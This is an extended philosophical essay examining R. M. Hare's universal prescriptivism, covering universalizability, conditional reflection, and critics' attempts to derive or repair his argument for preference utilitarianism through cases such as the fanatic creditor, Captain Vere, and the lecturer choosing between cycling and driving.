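Hare expected B to try to escape most often by pointing to a difference between the two debts. Some differences plainly matter, such as A being rich and B being penniless. But B might also propose that any left-handed only child of a lighthouse-keeper may jail his debtors and that nobody may jail him. B happens to be the only such person for miles around. His principle names no one, so it passes the test of universality. Even a principle in favour of people called Tim would pass, because anyone can have that name.

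Hare replied that B must imagine a case in which the other person has the special property and B lacks it. An imaginary case is enough, so it doesn't matter if nobody else will ever have all the properties B lists. If B invented the principle to protect himself, he would not accept prison if his creditor were the lighthouse-keeper's child, so he cannot sincerely hold the principle. Hare concluded that people can count a property as morally relevant only if they are prepared to let it count when others have it.

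The reply works well against a cheat but fails against someone who honestly believes that lighthouse-keepers' children deserve special treatment and would accept the consequences if he were not one of them. B also escapes the argument in the debtor case if he is so devoted to punishing debtors that he would willingly go to prison himself. Hare called such a person a fanatic.

### Universal egoism

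Hare would not count an egoist's claim that "Everyone ought to serve me" as a moral judgment, because it refers to the speaker. In *Freedom and Reason* he set aside an "ought" concerned with self-interest, or with the interests of "my family" or "my country", as belonging to a different kind of question. But another egoist may say "Everyone ought to serve himself." This principle, like "One ought not to lie to one's wife", contains no name, and it treats all agents alike.

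Hare therefore has to rely on prescriptivity, as he did with B. If everyone ought to serve himself, then a business partner who can safely empty the egoist's bank account ought to do it. The egoist must accept "Let him empty my account", which he presumably doesn't want. Rønnow-Rasmussen similarly argues that someone who accepts universalizability has to prescribe the same thing for every exactly similar case, so he cannot make an exception when he is the victim. This was a reply to a critic who suggested that egoists could accept universalizability while varying their prescriptions according to who was involved.

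The egoist can answer that he was never telling his partner to rob him. A bidder at an auction may think that her rival ought to keep bidding, given what the painting is worth to him, while hoping that he stops. She is describing what he has reason to do, not prescribing it. Hare would say that this is not the moral "ought", which brings the dispute back to his first premise. Universal egoism is consistent as a theory of what people have reason to do, as Sidgwick also thought. It becomes incoherent only for someone who prescribes it to everyone but does not want everyone to follow it. An egoist who enjoys a fight and is content for others to act against him can prescribe it sincerely.

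### Winch and Captain Vere

Peter Winch made a different argument against universalizability in a 1965 paper on Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. The story takes place on a British warship in 1797, soon after two mutinies in the fleet. The master-at-arms, Claggart, falsely accuses the sailor Billy Budd of inciting mutiny. Unable to answer because of his stammer, Billy strikes Claggart and kills him. The penalty is death, and Captain Vere condemns Billy to hang even though he believes him morally innocent.

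Winch concluded that he could not have condemned Billy in Vere's place, but he did not infer that Vere had acted wrongly. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability*, a defence of Winch, notes that many moral realists would insist that one of the two men must be mistaken, probably because he has misperceived the situation. Winch thought that both could be right, because a person deciding what he must do may be finding out something about himself. He exempted only a certain class of first-person moral judgments from universalizability, as an essay in The Montreal Review explains.

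Lilian Alweiss denies that the example proves Winch's point. In *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003), she argues that people face moral dilemmas only where moral theory fails to give them an answer. Lynette Reid reports in *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere* (2019) that Alweiss takes Vere to face a conflict between a moral duty and a political one. This reading would remove the clash of moral verdicts, but it requires treating a captain's duty to keep order in wartime as outside morality, and Vere could reasonably object.

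Hare has a simpler defence. Winch took universalizability to mean that what is right for one man is right for anyone else in similar circumstances. Hare's principle covers only people who are also *exactly like that man*, and Winch was not exactly like Vere. If what a person ought to do depends partly on character, Hare can accept both judgments. Anyone with Vere's character ought to condemn Billy in that situation, and anyone with Winch's character ought not to.

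This saves the premise but makes it less useful to anyone who hopes for convergence, since two captains could reach opposite verdicts on the same sailor without either making a mistake in logic. Meilaender makes a similar complaint using the case of Captain Oates, who walked out of a tent in the Antarctic to die. W. D. Hudson, defending Hare, supposed that Oates would have blamed anyone in his position who stayed inside. Meilaender doubts this, though he allows that Oates might have thought that someone with all his ideals, ranked in the same order, ought to go too. But if Oates had killed his companions to stretch his food supply, people would condemn him without asking about his ideals. Meilaender concludes that universalization properly applies to duties like the duty not to murder, and leaves people free to choose among worthwhile ways of life. Hare need not accept this limit, but the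 contrast shows how little he demands of Oates by asking him to judge an exact duplicate of himself the same way.

### Which partial moralities are contradictory

A mother sees her daughter Emma and two other children drowning, and can save either Emma or the other two. If she says that she ought to save Emma *because she is Emma*, and would deny that any other mother ought to do the same for a child just like her, she contradicts herself in Hare's sense of "ought". If she says that she ought to save Emma because Emma is her daughter, she only has to accept that other parents ought to put their own children first, even when that means leaving Emma to drown. Many parents would accept this, so their morality is consistent even though it is partial.

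The same goes for patriotism. "Everyone ought to put England first" can't be universalized because it names a particular country, unless "England" is short for a description, such as "the country with the oldest parliament", and the speaker would put any country that fitted it first. "Everyone ought to put his own country first" can be universalized, and so can a caste system that ranks people by their parents' occupation. A defender of caste must be willing to prescribe low status for himself in the hypothetical case where he was born to sweepers, but some low-born people have sincerely accepted such systems.

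Hare nevertheless claimed in *Freedom and Reason* that the utilitarian rule "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one" was a corollary of universalizability. Gale argues that this is a mistake. Treating like cases alike means only that if one person's interests count for more in one case, they must count for more in every similar case. A judge who always gives a landowner's interests twice the weight of a tenant's meets this requirement. So does someone who always gives double weight to the interests of people born in March. In *Rights, utility, and universalization* (1984), his reply to Mackie, Hare found it mysterious that people who believe in a right to equal concern object when utilitarians give equal interests equal weight. This reply may be a problem for critics who already believe in equal concern, but it gives the judge no reason to adopt that belief.

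Consistency therefore rules out only partiality that favors particular people or groups by name. Hare's argument against other kinds of partiality depends on what people are willing to prescribe for themselves if they were in the losers' position, and this varies with what they want. In *Moral Thinking* he tried to remove this variation by arguing that someone who fully knew what prison would be like for another person would want, as strongly as that person does, not to be imprisoned if he were in that person's position.

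## Taking on another person's preferences

A man who can't stand opera knows that his neighbour longs to hear *Rigoletto*. He can imagine being in her place, with her tastes as well as her circumstances. In chapter 5 of *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare claimed that two sentences are connected for anyone who does this properly. Rønnow-Rasmussen uses a similar example to explain them.

1. If I were in her place, I would want very much to hear *Rigoletto*.
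2. I now want, just as strongly, to hear *Rigoletto* if I should ever be in her place.

The first sentence is about a preference the man would have, while the second is about one he already has, concerning a situation he will never be in. Hare held that if the man knows the first is true and knows what her longing is like, the second must also be true, and he took this to be a conceptual truth. Allan Gibbard named the principle conditional reflection in 1988. In *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, Rabinowicz (2009) states it generally as the claim that anyone who fully knows what he would prefer in a hypothetical case must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength.

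Hare needed the principle of conditional reflection to deal with B, the creditor who owes nothing and so can easily prescribe prison for himself in an imaginary case. The principle implies that B cannot do this sincerely if he fully knows how much A dreads prison, because he then has an equally strong preference against going to prison if he were in A's position.

The principle is very plausible in everyday cases. A woman who has just eaten a large breakfast packs sandwiches for a long walk. She doesn't want a sandwich now, but she wants to have one if she gets hungry later. If she said she knew she would be ravenous on the walk but had no preference about whether she would have food, her friends would suspect that she hadn't really imagined being that hungry.

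Conditional reflection implies only that the man will gain a preference about what should happen if he were in his neighbour's place. He need not come to like opera, or even want her to hear it. Hare thought that people have to learn what others feel by means other than imagination, since they can just as easily imagine feelings that nobody has. They can do so by, for example, remembering their own experiences, listening to what others report, and assuming that people with similar bodies in similar situations feel similar things. Hare offered no new answer to scepticism about other minds, a problem he thought everybody faced.

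### The prescriptive "I"

Hare denied that facts alone imply any imperative, so he had to explain how predicting what someone would want could produce a preference. He answered that the prediction is not purely factual, because the word "I" is partly prescriptive. If I think of the person who is going to the dentist tomorrow as *myself*, I already want him not to suffer. Hare accepted that "I" also has descriptive links to a particular body, memories and personality, but he thought that calling someone "I" expresses much more concern for satisfying that person's preferences than for satisfying other people's. So when the man who hates opera says "if I were in her place", he already has some preference that her preferences be satisfied in that imagined case.

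Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that this doesn't fit Hare's account of prescribing as telling someone to make something the case. Someone who says "If I were in her place, I would want to hear *Rigoletto*" isn't telling anyone to do anything. Hare had also agreed, in his reply to Searle, that people who use a prescriptive word in an if-clause are not prescribing anything. So even if "I" were prescriptive in plain sentences, it is hard to see how using it in a sentence that begins "If I were" could create a preference.

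Rønnow-Rasmussen takes a second objection from Ingmar Persson, who asked why people could not use "I" purely descriptively. If they can call a man "courageous" without praising him, as Hare thought, they can presumably say "I" without expressing any special concern. A severely depressed patient may say, "I shall be in pain tomorrow, and I don't care." Something is wrong with him, but he knows whose pain he is talking about.

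Sobel, in *'Objective Prescriptions', A Possible 'Patch' for Universal Prescriptivism*, also denies that Hare can get his premises from the meanings of "ought" and "I". He points out that Hare relies heavily on these premises when he claims to prove that "archangels", imaginary beings with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, would never disagree about what anyone ought to do. Hare did not believe in moral facts, so he had to get this agreement from logic.

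### Being Napoleon

Napoleon very much wanted to win the battle of Waterloo. Suppose Smith thinks that all men like Napoleon ought to be defeated. By universalizability, he must prescribe defeat for the case in which he is Napoleon. By conditional reflection, he also has Napoleon's wish to win, as regards that case. But it isn't obvious that there is any case in which Smith is Napoleon.

C. C. W. Taylor argued in 1965 that nobody can imagine being another person, because nothing would count as Smith's being Napoleon. Smith can imagine how he would feel in command of the French army, or he can imagine how Napoleon felt. Neither is enough for Hare, because in the first case Smith keeps his own wishes, and in the second the wishes are still Napoleon's. Hare replied that "Smith is Napoleon" may well be contradictory, since the name "Smith" stands for someone with certain properties, but that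 "I" implies hardly any. For example, people would understand a notice on a stove that read "I am hot". Smith can therefore say "I might have been Napoleon" without contradicting himself.

Zeno Vendler accepted that "I" has no content of its own but denied that Smith was describing another possible situation. He thought that when Smith imagines being Napoleon, he imagines the same battle, with the same people in it, from a different point of view. Hare insisted that a world in which he was Napoleon would be a different world, although it would have all the same universal properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he even thought that he could consider situations in which he was a mountain or a tree, though there would be no point, since he could not care what happened to him if he became one. The encyclopedia suggests that he could more sensibly have said that Smith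 can imagine what it was like to be Napoleon, and that this may well give Smith mixed feelings about Waterloo. But Hare could not settle for this, because he needed Smith's principle about men like Napoleon to apply to Smith.

Rabinowicz argues that Hare faces a problem whether or not Vendler is right. Conditional reflection is plausible because people care about themselves in hypothetical situations as well as in the actual one. If Vendler is right, Smith is only looking at the world from another person's point of view, and his concern for himself gives him no reason to adopt that person's wishes. If Vendler is wrong, Smith's new preference is about himself in a different situation, so it doesn't conflict with anything he wants in his actual situation. Hare then has to find another way to combine the new preference with Smith's existing ones.

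Vendler seems to have the stronger argument. The woman who packs sandwiches cares about the hungry walker because that walker will have her body and remember her morning. Smith in Napoleon's place would have none of Smith's memories, tastes or projects, nor his body. If Smith says he doesn't mind what happens to "himself" in that case, he may be unsympathetic, but he hasn't misunderstood the word "himself".

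Hare also has to say how much weight Smith must give Napoleon's preferences. If "I" were fully prescriptive, Smith could not prescribe defeat for the case in which he was Napoleon, because Napoleon would never have wanted it. Nobody could then prescribe anything that any affected person opposed. Hare therefore needs Smith to give Napoleon's wish some weight, and the same weight he gives an equally strong wish in any other role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably asks how Hare could prove this from the logic of "I" and "ought".

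### The sadist and the torturer

A kind woman knows that if she were a sadist, she would badly want to hurt people. Conditional reflection implies that she must now want, just as badly, to be able to hurt people if she were a sadist. Rabinowicz points out that she doesn't want this, because she regards the preference as corrupt. Similarly, a father may suspect that in a burning house he would want above all to save himself, but he now wants himself to save his children even then.

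Hare could reply that the kind woman does have the sadistic preference but that her concern for the victims outweighs it. This would explain why she doesn't want the sadist to succeed. But she may not find even a weak preference of this kind in herself, and may hope that someone would stop her if she were a sadist. If Hare insisted that she must have the preference or else hasn't really imagined being a sadist, he would be assuming what he was trying to prove.

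Conditional reflection implies only that a torturer who perfectly understands his victim's pain doesn't want anyone to torture him if he is ever in the victim's place. Most torturers would readily agree to that and continue, since it doesn't imply that they will pity their victims. Such a torturer is therefore less of a problem for Hare than he may seem. Hare's argument applies to torturers only if they ask whether they ought to torture.

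A more difficult case is a torturer who does claim that he ought to torture his victim, an informer. He says, "If I were a traitor like him, I would scream just as he does, but I want it done to me all the same." He can predict everything the informer will say and knows exactly where it hurts. Hare would have to answer that the torturer doesn't fully know what the informer's suffering is like. Hare's distinction between pain and suffering gives this answer some support. Patients who have had a lobotomy may feel pain and not mind it, but suffering includes a desire for it to stop. So anyone who knows what the informer's suffering is like must know what it is like to want desperately for it to stop.

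The torturer can know that the informer wants the torture to stop without wanting this himself, even for the case in which he is the informer. Hare limited his claim to the kind of knowledge that moral thinking demands. The torturer lacks that knowledge only if it includes, by definition, sharing the informer's preference, and in that case more information about the informer would not supply what he lacks. He already has as full a model of the world as the general argument for convergence requires of a good reasoner.

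### Which preferences count

Even if people take on each other's preferences, Hare has to say which ones. Some preferences rest on ignorance, some concern a person's own future, and some concern other people's lives. Hare admitted that a complete theory of preferences was "beyond my grasp at the moment".

Hare dealt with preferences that rest on ignorance by borrowing an idea that the American philosopher Richard Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. A person exposes her desires to logic and the relevant facts, and her rational desires are the ones that survive. For example, someone who wants to spend the winter in the south of Sweden only to ski will probably stop wanting to go once he learns that it seldom snows there. Hare thought that people should count only the preferences that would survive this treatment. Some very odd preferences might survive it, and he thought these should count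 equally with all the others because they matter to the people who have them. Cruel desires might survive too, since a sadist need not be mistaken about anything. Some utilitarians, such as John Harsanyi, would exclude all malevolent preferences.

Peter Sandøe raised the case of people in Denmark who refused to give blood because they were afraid of catching AIDS. They would have agreed if they had understood how Danish clinics took blood, but some were never going to understand it. It seems pointless, and possibly harmful, to give them what they would have wanted if they had been better informed. Rønnow-Rasmussen agrees that in at least some such cases the actual desire should count, even though it is irrational. He also notes that only an omniscient being could know what anyone would want with full information. He suggests that we instead count the desires that, as far as we can tell, the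 other person would keep if he made full use of our well-founded beliefs. This is more practical, but it makes one person the judge of another's desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise warns that Brandt's idea leaves indefinite scope for paternalism.

Cognitive psychotherapy also fits badly with conditional reflection. Hare's principle concerns what I would prefer if I were exactly like the other person. If I were exactly like the frightened Dane, I would have his false beliefs about needles and would refuse to give blood. So conditional reflection gives me his actual preference, not the corrected one. Hare needs a separate argument for the correction, because it doesn't follow from the meaning of "I".

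People's preferences about their own future raise a different difficulty. A smoker may want now to refuse a cigarette in an hour, while knowing that he will want it then. Hare provisionally adopted a "requirement of prudence", under which people should not satisfy a present preference about the future at the expense of the preferences they will have when the time comes. Under this rule, the smoker should have his cigarette. Persson replied that this could be imprudent if the smoker's later preference depends on a poorer grasp of the facts, for example because he has stopped thinking about his lungs. Hare could say that cognitive psychotherapy would already have removed such a preference, but it might not remove it from the smoker's future self.

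Hare introduced this rule partly to avoid the question of whether a preference should count for more the longer it lasts. Brandt had asked whether a sadistic wish held for one angry hour should count only 1/720 as much as a wish held for a month. If duration matters, a preference that a woman held for forty years and has now abandoned might outweigh the one she has when she acts. If it doesn't, one person's wish counts the same whether it lasts a day or a lifetime, although two people's wishes count twice as much as one's. Hare later thought he could do without the rule, but he would then have had to deal with these questions.

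Preferences about things outside one's own experience are called external preferences. A man may want his neighbours not to have gay sex, even if he would never find out about it. Hare set such preferences aside because counting them had implausible results, though he still believed that a complete theory would give weight to every preference. Mane Hajdin argued in 1990 that Hare's method excludes them anyway. If I imagine being this man with his wish satisfied, and then with it frustrated, I imagine the same experiences, because he never learns what his neighbours do. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that conditional reflection is about what the man prefers, not how he feels, so anyone who takes on all his preferences will take on this one too. This is right, but it makes Hare's principle look less attractive, because whether the neighbours' private conduct is acceptable would then depend partly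 on how many people dislike the idea of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers two narrower meanings that Hare might have given to "I". A *sympathetic* "I" would take on only a person's preferences about his own experiences. An *egocentric* "I" would also take on Cheops's wish for a big funeral, because the wish refers to Cheops himself, but would still exclude the man's wish about his neighbours. Each choice leads to a different moral theory, and studying how English speakers use "I" would not show which is correct. The choice also matters for convergence. Gibbard argued that if external preferences count, two fully rational thinkers may still disagree. Hare was reluctant to exclude them because he treated ideals as preferences, and his later answer to the fanatic depended on weighing them.

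### Daskal's restricted argument

A servant's employers have brought him up to think that his comfort hardly matters. He only slightly prefers sleeping in a bed to sleeping on the kitchen floor. Anyone who takes on his preferences exactly as they are will also prefer the bed only slightly, and will hardly object to his sleeping on the floor. He has no false beliefs about beds or floors, so giving him more facts about them may not strengthen his preference.

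Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, makes a more limited argument that handles such cases better. Hare applied conditional reflection to both preferences and prescriptions, since he thought prescriptions simply express preferences. Daskal separates them. He is unsure whether people can criticise the preferences they would have in another situation, but he thinks they can criticise the prescriptions they would make there. The kind woman can predict that if she were a sadist she would tell everyone to let her hurt people, without telling them to do so now. On Daskal's version, people may have to take on what others would tend to prescribe if "evaluatively informed". For the servant, this means what he would ask for if he recognised his own worth, which is presumably a bed.

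This version keeps much of Hare's project. Daskal argues that it still places important constraints on moral judgments, so a master who thinks the servant ought to sleep on the floor faces an objection. But it does not lead to utilitarianism by itself. Daskal thinks it could strengthen a larger argument from Harsanyi and Gibbard. In that argument, people who object to a moral rule can be told that they would have agreed to it under fair conditions. He doubts that even this larger argument establishes traditional utilitarianism.

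The restriction weakens the case for convergence, because Daskal lets reasoners rely on what *they take to be* an informed view of the servant's worth. If the master sincerely believes that servants matter less, he will think that this servant already sees his own worth correctly and needs no bed. The master's critic will think that the servant's upbringing has distorted his view of himself. Both can apply the restricted principle carefully and reach different results, because they already disagreed about the servant's worth.

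### Logic, rationality or morality

The cases of the sadist and the burning house make it hard to believe that conditional reflection is a conceptual truth. The kind woman and the father understand "I", "know" and "prefer", and they do not contradict themselves when they reject a preference they expect they would have.

Rabinowicz suggests that the principle may instead be a norm of rationality, which people would satisfy if they were ideally well integrated and confident in themselves. He compares it to a similar principle about belief. If I know that I would expect rain on seeing a certain kind of cloud, I should already believe that such clouds make rain likely. Bas van Fraassen showed that someone who violates the principle about belief can be led to accept bets that together guarantee she loses money, provided she thinks the situation has some chance of arising. Rabinowicz once proposed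 a similar argument for preferences, but he now points out that it cannot help Hare, because I have zero chance of ever being in exactly another person's position, and nobody can lose money on a bet about something that has no chance of happening.

The principle about belief also has exceptions. A man may know that after six whiskies he would believe he could drive safely, but this gives him no reason to believe now that he could. He has good reason to distrust the belief he would have, just as the kind woman distrusts the desires she would have as a sadist. Conditional reflection is a reasonable norm for a person's own life if it allows for such cases. She should care now about what she would want later, unless she has reason to think that desire would be bad. This norm covers the examples of the walk and the dentist, and probably most of what people mean by prudence.

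Prudence does not cover the man who hates opera. He is not going to become his neighbour, and if he somehow had her body, her past and her tastes, there would be nothing left of him to be prudent about. If he still gives her longing as much weight as an equally strong wish of his own, he does so because he thinks it doesn't matter whose longing it is. That is an attractive moral assumption, and many people accept it on reflection, but it is very close to the impartiality that Hare wanted to derive. A creditor who rejects it can know everything about his debtor's dread of prison, plan sensibly for his own old age, and apply the same rules to everyone, without giving that dread as much weight as the debtor does.

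## From many people's preferences to one verdict

Suppose Hare was right about conditional reflection, despite the problems raised by the cases of sadists and burning houses. Someone who thinks carefully about a decision would then take on the preferences of everyone it affects, each at full strength. They would still have to combine these preferences into a single answer. Hare thought they would settle conflicts among them just as they settle conflicts among their own wishes, and would reach the answer that preference utilitarianism gives.

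Rabinowicz tests this with an example. A lecturer has agreed to see two students, John and Mary, without fixing a time. The department secretary phones him at home to say that they have arrived. The weather is beautiful and he would much rather cycle in than drive, but the students want him there as soon as possible. His preference for cycling has strength +4, John's preference against it −3, and Mary's −2. A preference utilitarian adds these up, gets 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, and concludes that the lecturer ought to drive, although neither student's preference is as strong as his.

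Hare's argument that the lecturer must reach this verdict himself goes as follows.

1. To judge that he ought to cycle, the lecturer must prescribe cycling (prescriptivity). Hare held that prescriptions express preferences, so the lecturer must prefer, all things considered, that he cycle.
2. He must prescribe the same for every situation with the same universal properties (universalizability). These include a situation in which he is in John's position, with John's wishes, and another in which he is in Mary's.
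3. If he is fully informed, he knows that he would be against the cycling with strength 3 in John's position and with strength 2 in Mary's.
4. He therefore now has equally strong preferences against the cycling in those two situations (conditional reflection).
5. All the conflicting preferences are now his own: +4, −3 and −2.
6. A rational person settles a conflict among his own preferences by weighing them according to their strength.
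7. The preferences against cycling together outweigh the one for it, so he must judge that he ought to drive.
8. The same reasoning works for any number of people, so moral judgments must give equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever has them.

Hare supported steps 5 and 6 with an example about parking. A motorist finds a bicycle in the only free space. If the bicycle is his own, and moving it is less of a nuisance than having nowhere to park, he moves it. If it belongs to someone who mildly objects, the motorist takes on that objection as his own preference about what should happen if he were the cyclist. Hare saw no reason for the motorist to decide differently in this case. A conflict between any number of people thus becomes a conflict among one person's preferences.

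If this worked, it would be a strong argument for convergence. John and Mary want something different from what the lecturer wants, but they would consider the same three positions, take on the same three preferences and also arrive at −1.

Coetzee (1992) points out in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* that Hare had changed his position. In *Freedom and Reason* and a 1976 article, Hare claimed to need only the logic of the moral concepts. Step 4 adds a claim about what it takes to know another person's preferences.

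### The No-Conflict Problem

G. F. Schueler in 1984 and Ingmar Persson in 1989 noticed that the lecturer's preferences don't seem to conflict, because they are about different situations. He is like a woman who wants an umbrella if it rains and sunglasses if it doesn't. He wants to cycle in the actual situation, and is against it only in a situation where he is John and in another where he is Mary. If he cycles, he satisfies the first preference and frustrates neither of the others, since he will never be John or Mary. Step 6 is a method for settling conflicts, but he doesn't have one to settle. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem.

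Elstein thinks Schueler overlooked part of Hare's procedure. The lecturer is looking for a universal prescription, so he has to try extending his own preference to the other situations, where it does meet opposing preferences. If only John is waiting, the lecturer extends his +4 to the situation in which he is John, where it outweighs a preference of −3. He can then prescribe cycling for both situations, and a utilitarian would agree, since 4 − 3 = +1. If John's preference had been −5, it would have outweighed the +4, and the lecturer would have had to drive.

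Persson showed that this fails once Mary is waiting too. The lecturer's +4 outweighs John's −3 in one situation and Mary's −2 in the other, but John's and Mary's preferences are never added together against it. So he can prescribe cycling for all three situations, although the total is −1. The method lets the strongest single preference prevail however many weaker ones oppose it. Elstein notes that preferences in favour of an act cannot be added together either. If two people want something done and a third opposes it slightly more strongly than either of them wants it, the third person's preference still blocks a judgment that it ought to be done.

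### Pretending not to know who one is

Persson suggested a repair that uses a veil of ignorance, a device made famous by John Rawls and John Harsanyi. The lecturer pretends not to know which of the three situations is the actual one and gives each an equal chance. The expected value of cycling is then (4 − 3 − 2)/3 = −1/3, so he drives. All three preferences now bear on one choice, because he treats each situation as possibly the real one.

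Hare would not accept this, and Persson saw that it fitted badly with the rest of the theory. Hare's deliberator is supposed to be rational and fully informed, and a rational person uses all the relevant information he has. But the veil makes the lecturer ignore that he is the one with the bicycle. Rabinowicz adds that someone who only pretends to accept the premises has no reason to actually accept the conclusion. He also doubts that a person can decide whether to do something while pretending that he might be the one it is done to.

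A veil can still be a good test of fairness. A child who cuts a cake without knowing which slice she will get has a strong reason to cut it evenly. But the lecturer would use such a test only if he already wanted to be fair to his students, and Hare was trying to show that the logic of "ought" required him to be fair. In his 1989 reply to Persson, Hare offered a different repair, but neither Rabinowicz nor Elstein finds it convincing.

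### The smallest change

In 1996 Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed that the lecturer should revise his preferences. To make a moral judgment, he needs the same preference about all three situations, but his current preferences are (+4, −3, −2). They borrowed a principle from theories of belief: people who have to change their beliefs should change them as little as possible. The lecturer should therefore move to the uniform set of preferences (x, x, x) closest to his current one.

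They measured closeness by ordinary straight-line distance, so the lecturer has to find the x that minimises (4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)². This comes to 29 if x is 0 and to 30 if x is −1. It is lowest, at 28⅔, when x is −1/3, the average of his three preferences. The average always gives the smallest total, so this method agrees with preference utilitarianism. It also works with more than two options. If the lecturer could also take a bus, he would average the preferences about each way of travelling and choose the one with the highest average.

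In his 2009 paper, Rabinowicz raised several doubts about his own proposal. People have a reason to keep as many of their beliefs as they can, because giving one up means giving up something they take to be true. It is not obvious that they have a similar reason to keep their preferences, although changing them takes effort. The proposal also follows Hare in treating a prescription as a kind of preference. Philosophers such as Michael Bratman distinguish wanting something from intending it, and accepting a prescription may likewise differ from having a preference.

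The most serious doubt is about how to measure the change. The measure must not favour the actual situation over the imaginary ones, since that would defeat the purpose of universalizing. But other measures also meet this condition. Three of them give these results for the lecturer's preferences.

| What the lecturer keeps as small as possible | His new preference about all three situations | Verdict |
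|---|---|---|
| The sum of the squared changes | −1/3 (the average) | Drive |
| The sum of the changes | −2 (the middle value) | Drive |
| The largest single change | +1/2 (halfway between the extremes) | Cycle |

Minimising the sum of the changes amounts to taking a majority vote. If the lecturer wanted to cycle with strength 6 and each of the two students objected with strength 1, the middle value would be −1 and he would have to drive, even though the preferences add up to +4. With only two people, this measure often gives no definite answer. For preferences of +3 and −2, any value from −2 to +3 requires the same total change.

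Only the average leads to utilitarianism, and it is hard to say why the lecturer should prefer it. Squaring the changes gives extra weight to large ones, which looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians don't share. Rabinowicz says he wishes he knew how to explain this. Elstein suggests that people already average when their own preferences conflict, so the squared measure extends this habit to conflicts between people. That may be so, but the lecturer has reason to extend the habit only if he should treat his students' preferences as he treats his own, which is what Hare set out to show.

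### Turning each preference into a reason

Elstein's own repair is closer to Hare's original argument. The lecturer extends all three of his preferences to all three situations at once. In the actual situation he then has a preference of +4 for cycling and preferences of −3 and −2 against it. These do conflict, and weighing them gives −1. He gets the same result in the other two situations, so his verdict is universal.

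The lecturer now seems to accept both that he ought to cycle and that he ought not to. Rabinowicz explains that these are only *pro tanto* judgments, each of which takes account of one consideration and can be outweighed by others. Such a judgment keeps its force even when outweighed, so a man who breaks a promise in order to take someone to hospital still had a reason to keep it. Hare recognised moral principles that hold at first sight but turn out to have exceptions, but as far as Rabinowicz knows, he never considered *pro tanto* judgments.

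Rabinowicz also asks why the lecturer should universalize each preference separately. Hare required people to universalize moral judgments, but a wish to cycle on a sunny morning isn't a moral judgment. Elstein answers that counting a preference in moral deliberation means treating it as a moral reason, and that moral reasons must be universal. If the lecturer's preference about John's situation is a reason there, it must also be a reason in the actual situation, which has the same universal properties.

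This seems the best of the repairs, but it depends on treating every preference as a reason whose weight matches its strength. Suppose the lecturer believes that the wishes of whoever has to make a journey count double. His principle names nobody, and he would apply it in John's favour if John were travelling. It gives 8 − 3 − 2 = +3, so he cycles. He may know exactly what his students want, and may even have taken on their preferences as Hare describes. Elstein says that only the strength of the preferences could determine the strength of the reasons, but the lecturer can deny this without contradicting himself.

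### One situation seen from several sides

If Vendler was right that imagining being John means viewing the same situation from John's position, the No-Conflict Problem disappears. The lecturer is then thinking about one morning and one journey, so his three preferences concern the same thing and he can weigh them in the ordinary way. Vendler thought this made Hare's argument easier.

The drawback, as with Smith and Napoleon, is that the lecturer's concern for himself no longer gives him a reason to take on the students' preferences. Rabinowicz (2010) makes a related point in *Odwracanie ról*, a reply to the philosopher Krzysztof Saja. Treating the three roles as different views of one real situation turns a conflict between people into a conflict within one person only if empathy is the same as sympathy, and Hare would not have accepted that they are the same. A good poker player, for example,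 can feel how badly her opponent wants an ace without wanting him to get one.

Elstein objects that Vendler's version makes no use of universalizability. If conditional reflection were enough, anyone who understood what other people want would have to be a utilitarian, which is absurd. Vendler in fact assumed that morality makes people indifferent between points of view, so impartiality was one of his premises. Elstein thinks that Hare can accept Vendler's picture and keep his own argument. When the lecturer imagines being John, he imagines a different combination of a world and a point of view within it, and Hare's two principles could apply to these combinations. This restores the separate situations that Elstein's repair needs, but it does not explain why the lecturer's concern for himself should extend to John's position.

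### Letting the strongest preference win

The lecturer might also adopt the rule that people should minimize the largest single frustrated preference. If he cycles, he frustrates John's preference of 3 and Mary's of 2, so the largest is 3. If he drives, he frustrates his own preference of 4. Under this rule, he should therefore cycle, whereas the utilitarian verdict is that he should drive.

This rule is impartial, since it doesn't depend on who has the strongest preference, and John and Mary would get the same answer if they applied it. It agrees with the last measure in the table and with Hare's method of extending one preference at a time. It also resembles T. M. Scanlon's view that people may object to a moral principle only on behalf of single individuals, so that John's and Mary's complaints do not add up to a bigger one. Logic, full information and impartiality do not rule it out.

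Utilitarians have a good argument against a rule that always protects the strongest preference. Suppose the same conflict arises on three mornings, and the lecturer, John and Mary take turns in the three positions. If whoever has the bicycle always cycles, each of them gets +4 once, −3 once and −2 once, so all three end up 1 worse off than if everyone had driven.

Harsanyi gave a general argument of this kind in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences among gambles, and the moral ranking of those gambles, are consistent in the way expected utility theory requires. He also assumed that the moral ranking matches any preference that everyone shares. He proved that the moral ranking must then order gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities. If people also agree to treat everyone alike on a common scale, the weights are equal and the result is utilitarian. Gibbard developed this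 line of thought in *Reconciling Our Aims* (2008).

People who care about how benefits are distributed can reject Harsanyi's assumption that moral preferences follow expected utility theory. If two friends want the last concert ticket equally, a utilitarian sees no difference between handing it to one of them and tossing a coin for it. Many people think the coin is better because it gives both friends a chance. This preference violates expected utility theory, which says a gamble can't be better than its best outcome, but it doesn't seem irrational. Supporters of the strongest-preference rule can also apply it to what happens to each person over all three mornings. They would then agree with utilitarians that everyone should drive, and disagree with them only when the burdens keep falling on the same people.

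Daskal doubts Harsanyi and Gibbard's conclusion, but he thinks they come fairly close to traditional utilitarianism. He also thinks they pose a harder challenge than people generally recognise to those who want a fair agreement without utilitarian results.

### Rawls and the separateness of persons

When burdens keep falling on the same people, summing preferences faces an objection from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he complained that utilitarianism takes a way of choosing that suits one person and applies it to a whole society, and that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A runner who gets up at five every morning to train loses sleep, but she is also the one who wins the race. If the lecturer gives up his ride, his students gain and nothing makes up for his loss.

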